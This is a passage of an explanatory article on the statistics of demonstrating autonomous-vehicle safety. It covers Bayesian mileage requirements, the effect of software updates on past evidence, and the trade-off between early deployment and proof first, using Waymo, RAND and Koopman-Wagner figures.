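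In their example, the assessor has some confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver and wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. In the worst case, a car that misses the 100-fold target is just slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The odds that the car is safe must reach 19:1, so the number of fatality-free miles required is

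n = ln(19/prior odds)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰).

An assessor who starts out 90% confident (prior odds of 9:1) needs 69 million miles, one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, and one who starts at 10% (odds of 1:9) needs 476 million. The 50% figure is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's.

After a single death, the assessor who was 90% confident would need about 1.56 billion miles by the same method. As with the valve, the worst prior puts the 90% probability on the safest systems allowed, which here are cars with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A single death nearly rules those cars out. If the assessor could justify putting the 90% at exactly 100 times safer, about 500 million miles would be enough.

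Good evidence from the design can therefore save hundreds of millions of miles of testing, but it has to justify the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how many similar systems with similar checks later proved free of safety faults. Few driverless cars have a long enough record for this. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), describes supporting strong enough prior beliefs as an unsolved problem.

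### What a software update does to past miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that splitting them by version would leave too few miles for a useful comparison. But passengers will ride with the latest version, which has driven only some of those miles.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many new miles a software update requires. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to satisfy an assessor who was initially 90% confident in it. The new version needs no more miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. Waymo's fleet would cover 19 million miles in about five weeks but would take ten months to cover 170 million, and the company might well update the software again before then.

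The new version needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor starts with weaker evidence. The assessor had strong evidence for the old design but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The new version may need fewer miles if the engineers can apply their original evidence directly to it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues add that developers may update a car to improve its performance, which is no reason to think it has become safer.

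A history of successful updates does not solve the problem either. The 2019 paper studied 528 occasions over 51 months when human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. Several statistical models predicted the distance to the next takeover from the trend, and the better ones gave a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts help a company plan its testing, but the latest update might break the trend, and the models would not reflect this until the new version began to fail.

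### Early deployment or proof first

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that developers can responsibly deploy a car before they have proof of its safety. They call their approach positive trust balance, and it has four parts:

- The developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable.
- Engineers follow established safety standards where these exist.
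- The company monitors the cars in service and uses what it learns to reduce uncertainty and correct faults.
- The company has a strong safety culture, so its staff do not lower their standards in the hope that later updates will fix the problems.

The developer must expect the car to be acceptably safe, but may be uncertain enough that unacceptable results remain possible. The developer therefore has to monitor near misses as well, because waiting for several deaths before acting would be too late.

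An incident in Austin in January 2026 shows why injury counts are not enough to judge safety. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so an injury rate would not include the incident. The worker's mistake also suggests that regulators should assess the remote staff along with the software.

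RAND's 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared 500 scenarios for introducing automated cars. In some, the cars were allowed into wide use once they were 10% safer than human drivers, and in others only once they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the earlier start saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

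Much of this benefit may depend on the assumption that automated cars improve faster when people use them. Suppose these cars could take over a tenth of American driving, and that about 3,500 people a year would otherwise die in that tenth. Suppose also that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers now and will eventually be 90% safer.

- If they will take ten years to improve under either policy, waiting costs about 350 lives a year, or 3,500 in all.
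- If they would take ten years in public service but fifteen in testing, waiting costs another 15,700 lives.

In the second case, more than four-fifths of the loss comes from slower learning. A regulator who thinks developers would learn just as much from simulation and supervised testing should expect a much smaller benefit from early use.

Koopman and Wagner point out that the RAND study also assumed that everyone knew exactly how safe the cars were at deployment. If regulators think the cars are 10% safer than human drivers but they are 30% more dangerous, cars doing a tenth of American driving would cause about 1,050 extra deaths a year. A test like Kalra and Paddock's would need about 3.6 billion miles to detect this from deaths alone. The cars would cover that distance in four days, with about 12 extra deaths. The eventual harm would depend mainly on how quickly regulators could withdraw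 the cars.

Early deployment is therefore much easier to justify when it is reversible. A taxi company can take its fleet off the road while human drivers are still available to replace it. This would be harder if most households had sold their cars. A small fleet also limits the damage while regulators look for earlier warning signs. If injury crashes were also 30% more frequent, regulators could detect the problem after about 10 million miles.

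Requiring proof first makes sense if regulators could not withdraw the cars in time. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible cause of crashes. An attack that affected every car at once might kill many people before monitoring could help, and a good safety record beforehand would be weak evidence against that risk. But regulators who demand proof also need a way to obtain it. Trained operators can make road tests safer by taking control, but then engineers have to infer what the car would have done without them. If only public use can provide enough evidence, requiring that evidence before public use would in effect ban the cars permanently.

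Deploying early and waiting both expose people to risks they have not agreed to. Early deployment puts pedestrians and other drivers near cars whose death rate is unknown, while waiting leaves them exposed to human drivers, in traffic that kills about 95 people a day at the 2013 rate. Koopman and Wagner say that a safety target should consider whether vulnerable road users face more danger, as well as the total number of deaths. Waymo's record on injuries to pedestrians and cyclists is reassuring. But if another company's cars protected their passengers and killed more pedestrians, pedestrians would still have reason to object, even if total deaths fell.

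### The decision under two priors

Suppose automated cars would cause either 80% fewer deaths than human drivers or twice as many. Per 100 million miles, the safer cars would save 0.872 lives, while the more dangerous ones would cause 1.09 additional deaths. If regulators had to decide once and for all, they should allow the cars only if the probability that the cars are safer is above 56%.

A confident regulator puts that probability at 90% and would allow the cars immediately, while a doubtful one puts it at 10% and would refuse. The table shows what each should believe after a trial of 271.3 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

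| Deaths in the trial | Confident regulator: probability that the cars are safer | Doubtful regulator: probability that the cars are safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% (allow) | 96% (allow) |
| 1 | 99% (allow) | 69% (allow) |
| 2 | 95% (allow) | 19% (refuse) |
| 3 | 65% (allow) | 2% (refuse) |
| 4 | 16% (refuse) | 0.2% (refuse) |

Both regulators would allow the cars after no deaths or one, and refuse them after four. After two or three, they would make opposite decisions from the same evidence. A more realistic prior would include the possibility that the cars are about as safe as human drivers. Three deaths would make that more likely, because human driving would also lead to about three.

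Whether the doubtful regulator should allow the trial depends on how many miles of later driving the result would affect. On average, the trial would cause 2.4 more deaths than human driving. If the regulator then approved the cars only after a trial with at most one death, this rule would save an average of 0.058 lives per 100 million later miles. The trial would save lives overall only if its result applied to more than about 4.1 billion later miles. Waymo's current fleet would take about 21 years to drive that far, but all the vehicles in the United States together would take less than half a day.

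Close monitoring makes the trial much easier to justify. If the regulator stopped it at the second death instead of waiting until the end, the expected number of extra deaths would fall from 2.4 to about 0.7. To justify the trial, its result would then need to apply to only about 1.1 billion later miles, which the current fleet would drive in less than six years.

Waymo's injury record makes a prior as low as 10% hard to defend for its cars on the streets they already use. A prior that low would be easier to defend for a company with no record, or for roads unlike those Waymo has driven on.
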